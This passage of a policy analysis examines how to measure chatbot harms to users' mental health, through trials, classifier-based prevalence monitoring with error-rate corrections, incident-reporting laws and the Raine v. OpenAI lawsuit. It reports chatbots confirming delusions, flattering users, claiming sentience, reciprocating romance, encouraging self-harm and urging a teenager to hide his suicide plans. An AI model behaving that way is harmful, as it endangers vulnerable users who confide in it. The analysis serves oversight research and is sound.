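Only the companies can run trials large enough to detect rare harms. Phang and colleagues put ChatGPT's weekly users at over 400 million in early 2025, so the 470,000 people in the example above would have been about one in 850 users. Companies often release features gradually anyway. If they choose at random who gets a feature first, the users still waiting serve as a comparison group, as the women with delayed access did in Mexico.

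The company would have to measure well-being as well as clicks and ratings. It could send the same short questionnaire to both groups after one, three and six months, and report how many people in each group didn't answer. The questionnaire would measure loneliness and sleep but detect hardly any psychotic episodes. To find those, researchers would need permission to link volunteers' accounts to their health records. Some cases never reach a hospital, and if the records captured only half of all cases, the trial would need about twice as many people.

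#### Independent cohorts and better records

Harms that take years to develop call for cohort studies, which follow the same people over time. Companies have little reason to pay for a study that might embarrass them in five years. A regulator could fund one through a levy on large operators and let a public research council choose the researchers. The cohort should include people who don't use chatbots, and the study should begin before many of the children in it have started using them. It would also need a budget for keeping in touch with participants, or it would lose track of them, as the Character.AI study did.

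Better medical records would cost much less. Bergson and colleagues recommend that psychiatrists routinely ask patients about AI use. If psychiatrists recorded the answer for every patient, including those who don't use chatbots or use them harmlessly, researchers would know how many patients use chatbots and could compare relapse rates between users and non-users. They couldn't be sure that chatbot use caused any difference they found.

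#### Standard scales

Trials are hard to compare when each uses its own questionnaires. Kirk and colleagues measured loneliness with eight questions from the UCLA scale, while Angelucci and colleagues used six from the De Jong Gierveld scale. Both used the WHO-5, a five-question measure of general well-being from the World Health Organization. A regulator could require the WHO-5, one loneliness scale and one scale for dependence on chatbots in every study, and let researchers add other measures.

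Companies should also have to register their outcomes and methods of analysis publicly before they see any results. A trial with four outcomes and nine groups allows many comparisons, and some will look significant by chance. Without registration, a company could publish only the most flattering one.

#### Ethical review

Academic trials need approval from an ethics committee, which checks that participants have agreed to take part and can get help if something goes wrong. A company that tests a warmer personality on a million users may treat the test as ordinary product development. A regulator could require independent review and participants' consent whenever a company experiments with features that might affect users' mental health. For children, the company would also need their parents' consent.

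Reviewers would also need to decide in advance when to stop a trial, such as after a certain number of suicidal crises in one group. The hardest decision is how much protection to add. A filter like the one Luettgau and colleagues used protects participants, but a company might then release the chatbot without it. Reviewers could require the company to keep any safeguard used in the trial, so that the trial tests the chatbot the public will use.

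## Monitoring of conversations after release

After release, companies can search users' conversations for signs of harm, such as talk of suicide, and estimate their prevalence, which is the share of users or messages that show a sign in a given period. These searches cover far more people than any trial, including people who would never volunteer for a study. A trial also takes months and may still be too small to catch rare crises, while operators receive new conversations every day. But the estimates depend on software that labels the conversations, and small errors in that software can change a rate severalfold.

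### How a company estimates prevalence

Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe how Pinterest, an image-sharing site, estimates how often its users see content that breaks its rules. A chatbot company could apply much the same method to conversations:

1. It defines the sign, with examples of what counts and what doesn't.
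2. It draws a random sample of a day's or a week's conversations.
3. A classifier, nowadays often a language model with written instructions, labels each one.
4. People label some of the same conversations, so that the company learns how often the classifier is wrong.
5. It calculates the rate and a margin of error.

Simple random sampling finds few examples of a rare sign. If one conversation in 2,000 mentions suicide, a sample of 10,000 will contain about five that do. Pinterest uses a rough risk score to sample likely violations more often, then weights the results to correct for this. Suppose, for illustration, that it picks one in 10 high-scoring items and one in 10,000 of the rest. Each high-scoring violation in the sample then counts as 10, and each low-scoring one as 10,000. The method raised the share of violations in Pinterest's samples by a factor of 6 to 11 without biasing the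 estimates.

Before relying on a new measure, Pinterest compares the classifier's labels with the majority vote of three people. People then continue to review a random part of each day's sample, because accuracy can drift when the classifier's underlying model, the policy or the content changes. The effort seems worthwhile because the measured rates correlated only weakly with confirmed user reports, so a company that relied on complaints would get different estimates.

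A chatbot company has to choose whether to count messages or users. If someone sends 60 messages in a night and one hints at suicide, the company flags only one message in 60 but counts that person as a flagged user. The share of users flagged also depends on the period, because more people will send at least one such message in a month than in a week.

Counting every user who has at least one flagged message can make heavy users look more distressed than they are. If a classifier wrongly flags one ordinary message in 10,000, someone who sends 10 messages a week has a 0.1% chance of being wrongly counted that week, while someone who sends 200 has about a 2% chance.

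### OpenAI's estimates of October 2025

OpenAI published prevalence estimates alongside the test results for its October 2025 update:

| Sign | Users active in a given week | Messages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% (possible signs) | 0.01% (possible signs) |
| Suicide | 0.15% (explicit signs of potential planning or intent) | 0.05% (explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent) |
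| Emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% (potentially heightened) | 0.03% (potentially heightened) |

ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users at the time, according to ABC7 News' *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly*. The percentages therefore correspond to about 560,000 people with possible signs of psychosis or mania, 1.2 million with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 1.2 million with heightened attachment. These numbers can't be added because some people showed more than one sign.

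OpenAI warned that because the signs are so rare, small differences in measurement can greatly change the reported numbers. It said the estimates may "change materially" as its definitions, methods and users' behavior change, and that later figures may not be comparable. It also said it has to accept some false positives to catch a useful share of the real cases.

The two suicide figures use different definitions. When Lena wrote that everyone would be better off without her, she hinted at suicide without mentioning a plan. Her message might count towards the 0.05% of messages, but she probably wouldn't count towards the 0.15% of users.

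#### Comparing model versions

OpenAI also used real traffic to compare its models against the August 15 version of GPT-5. It estimated that replies falling short of its standards had become 65% less common in difficult conversations about mental health, 65% in those about suicide, and roughly 80% in those about emotional reliance. These figures are closer to what a regulator needs because they describe the chatbot's behavior.

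OpenAI gave no starting rates. A 65% reduction would leave 3.5% of replies falling short if the earlier rate was 10%, or 0.35% if it was 1%. ABC7 News reported that ChatGPT failed to direct people to crisis helplines 9% of the time, apparently misreading the 91% score on OpenAI's deliberately hard test conversations.

The comparison could also mislead if the two versions handled different conversations. Around the same time, OpenAI had begun sending sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones, which may have changed the kinds of conversations each version handled. The comparison would be fairer if OpenAI randomly assigned users to the old or new version during the same weeks and labeled all the replies with the same classifier.

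#### Figures on teenagers

As of early December 2026, OpenAI doesn't appear to have updated its three prevalence estimates, but it published its first report on teenagers' use of ChatGPT in October 2026. Teenagers used ChatGPT for less than 15 minutes a day on average, and fewer than 2% used it for more than three hours at a stretch, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026), a Chinese news article based on Reuters reporting.

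Nearly half of the teenagers paused or ended the chat within five minutes of a reminder to take a break. OpenAI presents this as evidence that its measures work, but many chats would have ended within five minutes anyway. OpenAI could find out how many by withholding the reminder from a random group of teenagers and comparing them with the rest.

### False alarms and missed cases

A classifier can miss true cases or flag non-cases. Its sensitivity is the share of true cases that it flags, and its specificity is the share of non-cases that it leaves unflagged. When a sign is rare, specificity is especially important because nearly everyone is a non-case.

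If 0.07% of a million users have the sign, a classifier with 90% sensitivity flags 630 of those 700 people. If its specificity is 99.9%, it also flags 0.1% of the other 999,300 users, or about 999 people. The company sees 1,629 flagged users, most of whom don't have the sign, and a raw rate of 0.163%, more than twice the true rate.

Even at 99% specificity, the classifier wrongly flags about 9,993 users. The raw rate is about 1.06%, or 15 times the true rate, and only 6% of the flagged users have the sign.

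A company that knows both error rates can correct for them. The raw rate combines the true cases that the classifier catches and the false alarms among everyone else:

raw rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) solves this equation for the true rate, which gives a formula that Rogan and Gladen introduced in epidemiology in 1978:

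true rate = (raw rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example with 99.9% specificity, this is (0.00163 + 0.999 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.999 − 1), or 0.07%, the rate we started with.

OpenAI published neither error rate and didn't say whether it had corrected its estimates. If its 0.07% for psychosis and mania were a raw rate, the true rate could be much lower or higher:

| Sensitivity | Specificity | True rate | People among 800 million users |
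| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 99.95% | 0.022% | 180,000 |
| 90% | 100% | 0.078% | 620,000 |
| 20% | 100% | 0.35% | 2.8 million |

A reported rate therefore cannot be interpreted without both error rates. Even a rate of zero may mean little. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of AI agents that handle transactions, examined an automated grader that caught only about a fifth of the faults. The grader found no faults in one set of conversations, but that result did not show how many there were.

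#### Measuring the error rates

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) explains that a company needs human-labeled conversations to estimate both error rates. It needs a great many when the sign is rare. Suppose reviewers check 10,000 users without the sign and find that the classifier wrongly flagged 10 of them. The best estimate of the false alarm rate is 0.1%, but it could plausibly be anywhere from 0.05% to 0.18%. If the raw rate is 0.163%, the true rate could be anywhere from zero to about 0.13%.

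The correction also becomes unstable when sensitivity and specificity add up to only slightly more than 1 (*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, 2026). The formula then divides by a number close to zero, so a small error in either one changes the result a lot.

Reviewing the flagged users is a cheaper way to deal with false alarms. If reviewers checked 1,000 of the 1,629 flagged users in the example, they would find that about 390 had the sign, and the company could discard the flags on the other 610 or so.

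Missed cases are harder to count. The classifier missed 70 people among more than 998,000 unflagged users, and a random sample of 10,000 unflagged users would probably contain one of them or none. Pinterest's method of sampling by risk score would help, as long as the score didn't come from the same classifier, which would miss the same cases.

### Anthropic's analysis of Claude conversations

Anthropic uses a system that lets researchers study patterns in conversations without reading them. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) applied it to 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. A small model first discarded irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A larger model rated the rest on a scale of none, mild, moderate and severe, and described the behavior it found. Software then grouped similar descriptions, and a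 model summarized each group.

Sharma and colleagues looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. In 0.076% of conversations they found severe potential to distort beliefs, for example where Claude had confirmed a delusion. In about one conversation in 300, the user was severely vulnerable, for example in acute crisis. In 0.048% there were signs that a user's beliefs had actually become distorted, such as the user having acted on a false belief. They consider this last figure a lower bound, since people who act on bad advice may never come back to say so.

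They give a range of 0.045% to 0.052% for the 0.048% figure, but that range accounts only for sampling error. If the classifier wrongly flagged one conversation in 10,000, false alarms would make up about a fifth of the 0.048%.

Sharma and colleagues compared their classifiers with human labels. The small model's initial screening kept almost 90% of the relevant conversations and dropped the rest. More than 95% of the larger model's ratings were within one level of the human rating. That is a lenient standard on a four-level scale, because a program that rated every conversation "mild" would be within one level of every human rating except "severe".

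The system's privacy protections also meant that the researchers could analyze only one conversation at a time. If Lena starts a new chat every night, each might look only mildly worrying, and nobody would see that she has written every night for three weeks.

The study also tracked conversations that users rated with a thumbs up or down between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential for distortion rose, particularly after May 2025, around when Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. But different people may have been giving feedback by then, and Sharma and colleagues don't attribute the rise to any model. Users rated flagged conversations more positively than average, which is further evidence that user approval is a poor measure of safety.

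Anthropic's figures can't be compared with OpenAI's because Anthropic counted conversations while OpenAI counted users and messages, and because "severe vulnerability" covers more than suicidal planning. According to Moore and colleagues, Anthropic has also estimated that 2.9% of Claude conversations are "affective", a category that includes emotional support, advice and companionship. Most of those conversations may be harmless or helpful.

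### Donated chat logs

Outside researchers can follow the same person for months if that person donates their chat logs. Moore and colleagues' study of delusional spirals did this with 19 people who reported harm. A language model checked each message for 28 kinds of behavior. It labeled 15.5% of users' messages as showing delusional thinking and 21.2% of the chatbot's messages as misrepresenting the chatbot as sentient. These percentages can't be used to estimate rates among ordinary users, because the researchers excluded logs without signs of delusions.

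The logs are more useful for showing how conversations develop. When a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to express romantic interest in return within the next three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply that it was sentient. Conversations continued for more than twice as long after a romantic message as after other messages. Romantic talk may keep people chatting, or people who are already attached may talk romantically and stay longer.

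When users expressed suicidal thoughts, the chatbot discouraged self-harm or referred them to outside help in 56.4% of cases. In 9.9%, it encouraged or facilitated self-harm. Most of the chats were with GPT-4o, so these rates may not hold for current models, but the findings are still serious because they come from real crises rather than tests.

Moore and colleagues also checked by hand every message the classifier had flagged for suicidal or violent thoughts. Of the 81 flagged for suicidal thoughts, 69 were genuine, but only 82 of the 133 flagged for violent thoughts were. The researchers had set a high threshold for labels about harm, which reduces false alarms but misses more cases. They did not review every unflagged message, so nobody knows how many cases the classifier missed.

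Across all 28 labels, the classifier agreed with the human majority 77.9% of the time on a test sample in which it had flagged half of the messages. That may be adequate for describing logs full of delusions. In ordinary traffic, where such messages are rare, a classifier of this quality could produce far more false alarms than real cases. Moore and colleagues say they didn't design the classifier to detect delusional conversations in general, and they recommend "healthy uncertainty" about any prevalence figure from a language model.

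### Signs, diagnoses and causes

Even a perfect classifier can assess only what a person has typed. A message about being watched by spies may come from someone who is ill, a novelist, or a woman worried about her brother. Moore and colleagues revised their classifier many times before it could separate role-play from sincere statements.

One message can't show that a person holds a belief against all evidence, and a diagnosis also requires a medical history. OpenAI's phrase "possible signs" is therefore appropriate for its estimate of 0.07% of users, and headlines that report half a million psychotic users are wrong.

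A sign of distress in a conversation doesn't prove that the chatbot caused it, because the person may have been in distress before opening the app. If the rate of these signs rises, a new model could be making people worse, but it could also be that more people in distress are using the chatbot, or that they now trust it enough to mention suicide. In the last case, the higher rate might be a good sign if the chatbot then got them to call someone.

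A randomized rollout could help separate these explanations. The company would still need to check that its classifier worked equally well on both groups of users, since a warmer chatbot may change how people write.

### Privacy and detection

Before her death, 29-year-old Sophie Rottenberg told ChatGPT about her suicidal thoughts but didn't tell her therapist, her parents or her best friend, according to NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026). Her death makes it hard to argue that companies should never look for such messages.

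Estimating how often a harm occurs intrudes on users much less than identifying the people affected. An operator can make the estimate from a sample without names and then delete the sample. Pinterest uses its labels only for statistics and takes no action against anyone because of them. To help someone like Rottenberg, an operator would have to link a message to an account and act quickly.

The right balance between missed cases and false alarms depends on what the operator does after flagging a user. In the example of a million users, showing a crisis line to all 1,629 flagged people would do little harm. Contacting all of their families would alarm 999 of them needlessly and might reveal private conversations. Teenagers who heard about it might stop confiding in the chatbot and not turn to anyone else. An operator could therefore use a sensitive classifier to offer help on screen and have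 a trained person review a case before contacting anyone.

OpenAI estimates that 1.2 million people a week show signs of suicidal planning. Spending five minutes on each person would take 2,500 full-time human reviewers. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up with disturbing messages.

OpenAI already alerts parents to some dangerous chats. Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute tested these alerts after OpenAI launched a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August 2026. Its testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's, but no alerts arrived (*ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, 2026).

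According to 凤凰网, OpenAI replied that alerts can take hours to become active after a parent and a teenager link their accounts, and that most of the tests had probably ended before then. Common Sense Media said that some accounts had been linked for long enough. Only accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations produced an alert. Repeating the test on accounts linked a week earlier would easily settle the dispute. If OpenAI is right, a teenager in crisis on the first evening after linking would still be unprotected.

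*AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (Lange, 2026) argues that developers have a duty to monitor for harm. Some harms build up too gradually for users to notice, but the developer could see them in its data. Lange considers failing to look a wrong in itself, whether or not the developer could have prevented the harm. But he recognizes that the ability to detect what users can't see gives the developer more power over them.

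His argument is persuasive for aggregate monitoring, which places little burden on any one user. It gives less support to identifying individuals, because a person may reasonably prefer not to be watched, even at the risk that harm to them goes unnoticed. Lange proposes that independent reviewers examine a developer's monitoring, including any claim that it would be too expensive, and have the authority to publish their findings.

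### What a reporting rule should specify

If a rule only required companies to report "the prevalence of suicidal users", their numbers would not be comparable. California's SB 243 will require yearly counts of crisis referrals, but these counts depend on how readily a chatbot gives out a helpline number. A rule on prevalence should specify at least five things.

The regulator should publish a definition of each sign, with examples of borderline messages, including hints like Lena's. It should set the reporting period and require companies to report both the share of users and the share of messages that meet the same definition. For conversations that show each sign, companies should also report the share in which the chatbot gave a bad reply. Moore and colleagues' public list of 28 behaviors would be a good starting point, but each company would have to test its classifier on ordinary conversations.

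**Error rates.** Each report should give the raw rate, the classifier's sensitivity and specificity, the number of conversations people checked, and the corrected rate with a range that reflects all these uncertainties. Companies should measure the error rates separately for each major language, and again whenever the classifier changes. Regulators shouldn't punish a company just because its reported rate is high, since that would give companies a reason to use classifiers that miss cases.

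**Age groups.** Companies could use the FTC's four age groups, ideally dividing the oldest one further. They should also report how accurately they determine age. OpenAI treats users as teenagers if they give an age between 13 and 17 or if its system estimates that they are under 18, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026). Suppose a service has 5 million teenagers and 95 million adults, and its system recognizes 90% of the teenagers but mistakes 2% of the adults for teenagers (all figures are invented). Adults would then make up about 30% of the "teenage" group. Companies may also need to sample more teenagers, because a sample of 5,000 would contain only seven or eight cases if the true rate were 0.15%.

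Reports should list the dates of changes to the model, its safeguards, the classifier and the definitions. When a company changes its classifier, it should run the old and new ones on the same sample of conversations for at least a month. Otherwise, nobody could tell whether a fall in the rate of flagged conversations came from a safer chatbot or a less sensitive classifier.

**Outside verification.** Clinicians who don't work for the company should label a random sample of its conversations, with names removed. They should do this on the company's premises, without seeing the classifier's labels. The sample should include unflagged conversations, selected so that it is likely to contain cases the classifier missed. Evaluators could also hold test conversations from ordinary-looking accounts and check how many the classifier flags, as the Youth AI Safety Institute did with parental alerts.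 Moore and colleagues want companies to share anonymized data on harmful and borderline cases with independent researchers through secure repositories. Borderline cases would be especially valuable because they could reveal early warning signs.

Pinterest published its method but kept its rates for sensitive policies confidential. OpenAI published its rates but not how often its classifiers make errors. A regulator should require both the rates and the classifiers' error rates.

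## Incident reports, complaints and lawsuits

Monitoring searches millions of conversations for signs that somebody defined in advance, while an incident report describes something that happened to one person. Lena's mother has never seen the chat logs, but she could report that her daughter stopped going out and is now in hospital, which the operator could not learn from a classifier. Reports can also reveal problems that nobody was looking for, as users' complaints about the flattering GPT-4o update did in April 2025. They are a poor guide to how common a harm is, because most people who come to harm never report it, and those who do may not be typical.

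### Four choices in any reporting system

The designer of a reporting system must decide which events count, what a report contains, who must or may report, and who receives the reports. A bad decision on any of these can make the others irrelevant. For example, a law could require detailed reports within a day, but the regulator could still learn nothing about Lena if only the operator had to report and didn't know she was in hospital.

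| Rule | Events | Information | Who reports | Who receives it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California's SB 243 | Referrals to crisis services | Yearly count, description of protocols | Operators | Office of Suicide Prevention |
| Adam's Law, operators' channel | Incidents involving a risk to a child | Not specified | Any third party | The operator |
| Adam's Law, state complaint system | Complaints about companion chatbots | Not specified | Consumers | Attorney General |
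| EU AI Act, most advanced models | Deaths, serious harm to health and other serious incidents | Events, the model's role, causes, response | Developers | AI Office and national authorities |
| California's SB 53 | Catastrophic harm, some security breaches and losses of control | Date, short description, why it qualifies | Developers of the most advanced models; the public may also report | Office of Emergency Services |

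#### SB 243 and crisis referrals

Governor Newsom signed SB 243, California's first law on companion chatbots, in October 2025. From July 1, 2027, operators must report annually to the state public health department's Office of Suicide Prevention. They must state how many times they referred users to a crisis service in the previous calendar year and describe their protocols for detecting and responding to suicidal thoughts. The report may contain nothing else, and the office must post the data on its website.

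The count measures the chatbot's actions rather than what happened to users. Lena's case would add one referral to the operator's total because the chatbot gave her the number of a crisis line. The report would include neither the chatbot's remark about her mother nor Lena's stay in hospital.

Suppose one operator shows a helpline number whenever a user sounds sad and reports 2 million referrals, while another rarely recognizes suicidal thoughts and reports 5,000 (invented figures). The second operator would look safer, although it is probably worse at protecting users. The report doesn't include the number of users, so the office couldn't calculate a rate. The descriptions of protocols may be more useful, since they would at least show which operators have no serious method. A sudden change in one operator's count would also be a good reason to ask what had happened.

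#### Adam's Law: two channels and a duty to keep records

The assessments and audits under Adam's Law depend on what the operator chooses to examine, but the law also lets other people submit evidence. From July 1, 2027, an operator that admits children must offer a public channel for third parties to report incidents directly to it, according to the text published by CalMatters. A parent, teacher or doctor could use this channel.

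The act doesn't require the operator to investigate these reports, answer them, count them or pass them on to the state. Families can't sue over a missing reporting channel either.

By January 1, 2028, the Attorney General must set up a separate system for consumer complaints about companion chatbots. This system isn't limited to children, so a 30-year-old who uses an adults-only app could also complain. The act doesn't specify what information the complaint form must collect. It would be useful to collect the product's name, the dates, the user's age, what happened afterwards, and whether the user consents to the state obtaining the conversation.

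The third provision requires an operator to preserve a child's conversations that indicate serious self-harm, or a risk of it, for at least three years in a form that others can use. The operator must not delete the account during that time. The duty applies once the operator has notified a parent about a credible and imminent threat, or knows that a child has died or seriously self-harmed "based on the child user's conversations with the companion chatbot".

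The first trigger has a gap. When an operator sees an imminent threat, it may connect the child directly to a crisis helpline instead of notifying a parent. If Lena's operator did that and never learned what happened to her, it would seem to have no duty under this provision to keep her conversations.

The duty also covers only conversations that indicate self-harm or a risk of it. It might not cover the third week of Lena's log, in which the chatbot told her it understood her better than her friends did, although that week would help show how her reliance developed. The three-year retention period may be too short. California generally lets a person injured as a child sue until two years after turning 18, so someone harmed at 13 could sue at 19, after the operator had lawfully deleted the evidence.

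#### Serious incidents in the EU

Serious incidents under the EU AI Act include those in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to a death or to serious harm to a person's health. The code of practice for general-purpose models makes clear that health includes mental health. A developer that has signed the code must send a first report within 10 days of learning that its model was involved in a death, or within 15 days for serious harm to health. The final report is due 60 days after the developer resolves the incident.

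In these reports, the developer must describe the chain of events, the harm, the model's role and the developer's response, and analyze the root cause. Under the code, developers should also check sources outside their own data, such as media reports, social media and incident databases, and make it easier for users and other companies to report incidents.

Still, a deadline matters only once a developer has connected a person's breakdown with its model. If Lena's companion app runs on another company's model, that company may never hear of her. There is also no specific date on which emotional reliance becomes serious. A death would clearly meet the Act's definition, but a year of gradual isolation might not. Mengesha and colleagues criticize the definition for excluding many harms that most people would consider serious.

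The Act has a separate reporting duty, with similar deadlines, for high-risk systems, but most chatbots aren't in that category. Those reports go to national authorities, while reports about the most advanced models go to the AI Office. Mengesha and colleagues point out that nobody has to combine or publish the two sets. A researcher therefore couldn't use them to find out whether the same problem had occurred in several countries.

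#### Laws on catastrophic risk

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act also require incident reports, but only from a handful of developers of the most advanced models. According to Mengesha and colleagues, the reporting rules cover only catastrophic harms, security breaches and losses of control. SB 53 generally gives developers 15 days to report, and RAISE, which takes effect in 2027, gives them 72 hours.

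SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a cause such as help with a biological weapon, an autonomous cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's control. If a chatbot contributed to 60 separate suicides, the deaths would exceed 50, but they would not be a single incident and would probably not involve any of the listed causes. These laws suit the dangers they address, but a legislature that wants to learn about user harm needs a different law.

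### Counts without numbers of users

Reports are tempting to count, and the counts are easy to misread. Imagine a general assistant with 50 million users and a companion app with 100,000. Each year the assistant seriously harms one user in 100,000, and the app harms one in 1,000. One in ten of the people harmed files a report. (All figures are invented.)

| | General assistant | Companion app |
| --- | --- | --- |
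| Users | 50 million | 100,000 |
| People harmed | 500 | 100 |
| Reports | 50 | 10 |
| Reports per million users | 1 | 100 |

The assistant draws five times as many reports, but a user of the app is 100 times as likely to be harmed. A regulator looking for the more dangerous design would therefore investigate the wrong product first if it ranked them by complaints. It might still have good reason to investigate the assistant, which harms more people in total.

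Even after adjusting for the number of users, report counts can be misleading because people are more likely to report harm from some products than others. If news coverage led twice as many of the people harmed by the assistant to report it next year, reports would rise from 50 to 100 even if the assistant behaved the same. Users of the companion app may be too embarrassed to report harm at all.

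#### Separating harm from exposure

Mengesha and colleagues propose a method for dealing with this problem. An analyst first writes a precise question that specifies who is at risk, what exposes them, which event counts as harm, and over what period. The analyst then estimates total harm and total exposure in two periods, and compares how fast each has changed. There are four possible trends:

- *Escalating*: harm per exposure is rising, and exposure is steady or rising.
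- *Mitigating*: exposure is rising, but harm per exposure is steady or falling.
- *Concentrating*: exposure is falling, but harm per exposure is steady or rising.
- *Receding*: harm per exposure is falling, and exposure is steady or falling.

If the data are too uncertain, the analyst declines to classify the trend.

Mengesha and colleagues tried this on conversations in which Americans sought support about suicide or self-harm. They estimated that conversations in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it rose from 2.4 million in 2024 to 4 million in 2025, while the total number of these support conversations rose from 4 million to 12 million. The share with a bad response therefore fell from 60% to about 33%. They classified the trend as mitigating, with a weight of 58.6%, compared with 31.6% for unclassifiable and 9.8% for escalating.

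Those estimates in the millions are not very reliable. Mengesha and colleagues took the share of bad responses from OpenAI's scores on its deliberately hard test conversations, which don't represent ordinary use. They also assumed that OpenAI's October 2025 estimate of how many users show signs of suicidal planning held for both years and for every company's chatbots. The apparent improvement therefore comes almost entirely from OpenAI's test results.

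The method also compares whole periods, so it can miss a short crisis. If a chatbot became dangerous in April and safe again in May, as GPT-4o arguably did in 2025, harm could still appear to follow a steady trend over the year.

#### What incident databases contain

Public incident databases collect mainly news stories about AI failures, and a raw count of entries can be a poor measure of how many individual cases they contain. Mengesha and colleagues searched two of these databases for the same case study. In the monitor run by the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, they found 8 matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After they removed duplicates and general stories about risks, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

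A language model's count of people harmed in the AI Incident Database rose from two in 2024 to between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025. Most of the increase came from two entries, one of them about OpenAI's estimate of how many users show signs of suicidal thoughts. A company that publishes such an estimate could therefore appear to have caused many more incidents than one that doesn't.

Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026), in *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, used the same database to examine whether companies do what post-release rules call for. They selected 480 incidents from 2020 to 2026, involving many kinds of AI, and searched the reports for words suggesting monitoring, notification or withdrawal of a system. They compared the results with nine provisions from the EU AI Act, the EU's data protection law and a voluntary framework from NIST, the US standards agency.

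Mumtaz and colleagues found that 77.1% of incidents showed no evidence of the monitoring that the AI Act describes. Among incidents serious enough for the Act's reporting duty, 82.9% showed no sign of a report to an authority. But a news story would rarely mention a confidential report, and the Act didn't exist when many of the incidents happened. The researchers label the missing monitoring "non-compliant", although they say their coding can't replace a legal judgment. It's safer to read the figures as a measure of how much monitoring and reporting the public can see.

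Their most striking comparison has a similar weakness. Of the incidents that companies detected themselves, 87.5% fully or partly met the monitoring standard, compared with 5.3% of those that outsiders detected. But the coding took account of who detected the incident, so the first group was almost certain to score higher. That group also contained only 24 incidents.

Journalists, users, researchers, regulators or courts revealed the other 456 incidents, or 95%. That share is probably an overestimate, because problems that companies find and fix quietly seldom reach a public database. Even so, it supports California's decision to give third parties their own channel for reporting incidents.

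### Putting individual reports together

A single complaint may describe a one-off event or be the first sign of a widespread fault. In *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026) propose systems that collect many people's reports about one AI product and look for patterns, with rules set in advance for which patterns should lead to action. They base their position paper on examples from other fields and know of no such public system in mainstream use for AI.

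Their main model is the US system for reporting health problems after vaccination. Officials look for problems that appear more often than expected after a particular vaccine. Early in the Covid-19 vaccination campaign, doctors noticed cases of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle. Later analysis of the reports helped show that the extra risk was concentrated in younger men, which no individual doctor's cases could have shown clearly.

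A reporting system for chatbots could find similar patterns if reports recorded the user's age and the product version. For example, most complaints that a chatbot discouraged contact with parents might come from teenagers with memory switched on. The regulator could then order a test of that combination. The regulator would need usage figures from the operator to judge whether the number of complaints was unusual, just as vaccine officials need to know how many people received each vaccine.

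Dai and colleagues contrast the vaccine model with the complaint database of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a US agency. The bureau forwards each complaint to the bank or lender concerned, which must respond, but Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement or legislation that resulted from patterns in the complaints. California's Attorney General could build either kind of system by 2028, and the vaccine model would produce much better evidence.

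Social media already alerts developers to some harms, but unreliably. Complaints about GPT-4o's flattery spread quickly on X because the examples were funny or alarming, and OpenAI withdrew the update within days. Around the same time, people on Reddit were describing partners and relatives who had developed spiritual delusions over weeks of chatting. Those stories were harder to joke about, and the problem was harder to fix by restoring an old version. OpenAI didn't publish test results on psychosis until October.

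The proposal includes reports from friends and family, which are essential because someone who believes that a chatbot has chosen them for a mission won't complain about it, but their husband might. However, he may have no transcript and may be wrong about what the chatbot wrote. Rivals or campaigners could also flood a system with reports. A regulator could handle both problems by checking a random sample of reports against the operator's logs, with the user's permission.

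Who runs the reporting system also matters. An operator can compare a complaint with its logs and fix the product, but it can also ignore the complaint. A public agency is more independent but has less information. Requiring operators to send the agency a copy of every serious complaint, with identifying details removed, would combine some advantages of both.

### Lawsuits as evidence

A lawsuit can reveal far more about a single case than any report form, because the parties may obtain complete conversations and internal documents and question employees under oath. But the complaint and the company's answer each give one side's account, and neither is a finding of fact, even when it quotes real messages.

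#### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in the autumn of 2024 and died by suicide in April 2025. His father found the ChatGPT conversations on Adam's phone. In August 2025, his parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in a state court in San Francisco.

Their complaint quotes many of the messages, including an exchange in which Adam wrote that he wanted to leave a sign of his plans where his family would find it and stop him, and ChatGPT urged him not to leave it. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence, and that the flags rose from two or three a week in December to over 20 a week by April. If that is right, the company had the information it needed to recognize a crisis, whether or not any employee saw it.

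Other numbers in the complaint are harder to interpret. According to the family, ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times, about six times as often as Adam did. That count would include both replies that urged him to call a suicide hotline and replies that helped him plan, so someone would have to read them to know how many were harmful.

In November 2025, OpenAI denied causing Adam's death. It argued that the complaint quoted the conversations selectively, that Adam had suicidal thoughts for years before using ChatGPT, and that he had broken its terms of use. It also said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. The company gave the court fuller transcripts under seal, so the public can't check which side's selection is fairer.

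Both sides may be right about the messages they cite. A chatbot can recommend a crisis line 100 times and still give one reply that persuades a teenager to hide his plans. Under SB 243, those conversations would add 100 or more referrals to a yearly total, which a reader might take as a sign that the safeguards had worked.

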